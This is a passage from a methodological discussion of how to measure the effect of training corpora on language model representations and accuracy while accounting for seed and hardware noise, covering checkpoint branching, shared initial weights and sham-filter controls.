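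The 75 finished models with 1 billion parameters from Magnusson and colleagues, three of them trained on C4, are a much closer match for the toxicity probes. Fitting the same probes to all 75 would show how much average head accuracy varies between seeds at that size. These models trained on about 100 billion tokens, four to five times as many as the toxicity models, so checkpoints from around 20 to 25 billion tokens might be a better match. The learning rate at those checkpoints would still be fairly high, which is another difference in recipe.

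If a researcher takes the estimate of seed variation from earlier runs, they have to assume that the new runs vary as much as the earlier ones. Their claim that the gap between corpora is larger than expected from seed variation depends on that assumption. With one run on each corpus, nobody can check it, and it could be false if a corpus makes training less stable.

### Branching from a shared checkpoint

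Another way to save compute is to train one model partway, then continue training one copy on corpus A and another on corpus B. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They restored a checkpoint and its optimiser state, changed selected documents, and kept the rest of the text in its original order. Because the branches lasted only 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, the researchers could repeat each condition three to five times.

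Repeating the training from the same starting point on the same text still gave different results, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to noise from splitting the computation across many chips. In one experiment, they selected questions that the original model had just learned to answer, so its accuracy on them was 100 percent. When they repeated the same stretch of training on unchanged text, average accuracy was 78 to 90 percent, depending on the model and the question set. Anyone comparing the edited branch with the original model would have counted this loss as an effect of the edits.

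They compared the edited branches with the repeats instead. For the smaller model, MMLU accuracy fell from 89.8 to 76.0 percent when they replaced the documents that one search method had linked to the questions. The standard deviations were below 1 point, so this effect is clear. When they replaced the documents that a second search method had linked, accuracy fell only to 86.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and three repeats are too few to distinguish that drop from noise.

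In a related experiment on simple facts, Nadkarni and colleagues also tracked questions they had not targeted and found that accuracy on them barely changed. Random variation between branches would probably have affected both targeted and untargeted questions, so this control strengthens the result without further runs. A study of representations could use the same control by probing for properties unrelated to the edited documents.

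Branching assumes that the checkpoint is typical and that the text's effect appears within the branch. It also limits the claim to what the text does at that stage of that model's training. Branching late reduces the noise, but it can also reduce the data effect. Two corpora might produce very different representations if used from the start, yet barely change a model whose representations have already stabilised. Repeated runs from one checkpoint measure only the variation that arises after the split, so a researcher needs several independent checkpoints to generalise to the training recipe, as in the paired part of the gender-bias study.

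### Sharing the initial weights and most of the text

If corpus B is a filtered version of corpus A, the two runs can share their initial weights and most of their documents, in the same order. This closer pairing removes little noise if the first difference comes early. Suppose the filter replaces 5 percent of the sequences at random, and each training step uses 1,024 of them. About 51 sequences would differ between the runs in the first step. In the experiments with branched character-level models, copies that separated after 0.5 percent of training showed nearly all of the usual disagreement.

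Comparing one filtered run with one unfiltered run from the same initial weights assumes that the runs stay correlated even though their training diverges, which a single pair can't show. A useful control is a sham filter, which replaces the same number of sequences with others drawn from the same source. If the real filter changes the representation no more than several sham filters do, the content of the removed text probably isn't responsible for the change. This comparison supports a claim only about the chosen initial weights, unless the researcher repeats the whole set of runs from other seeds.
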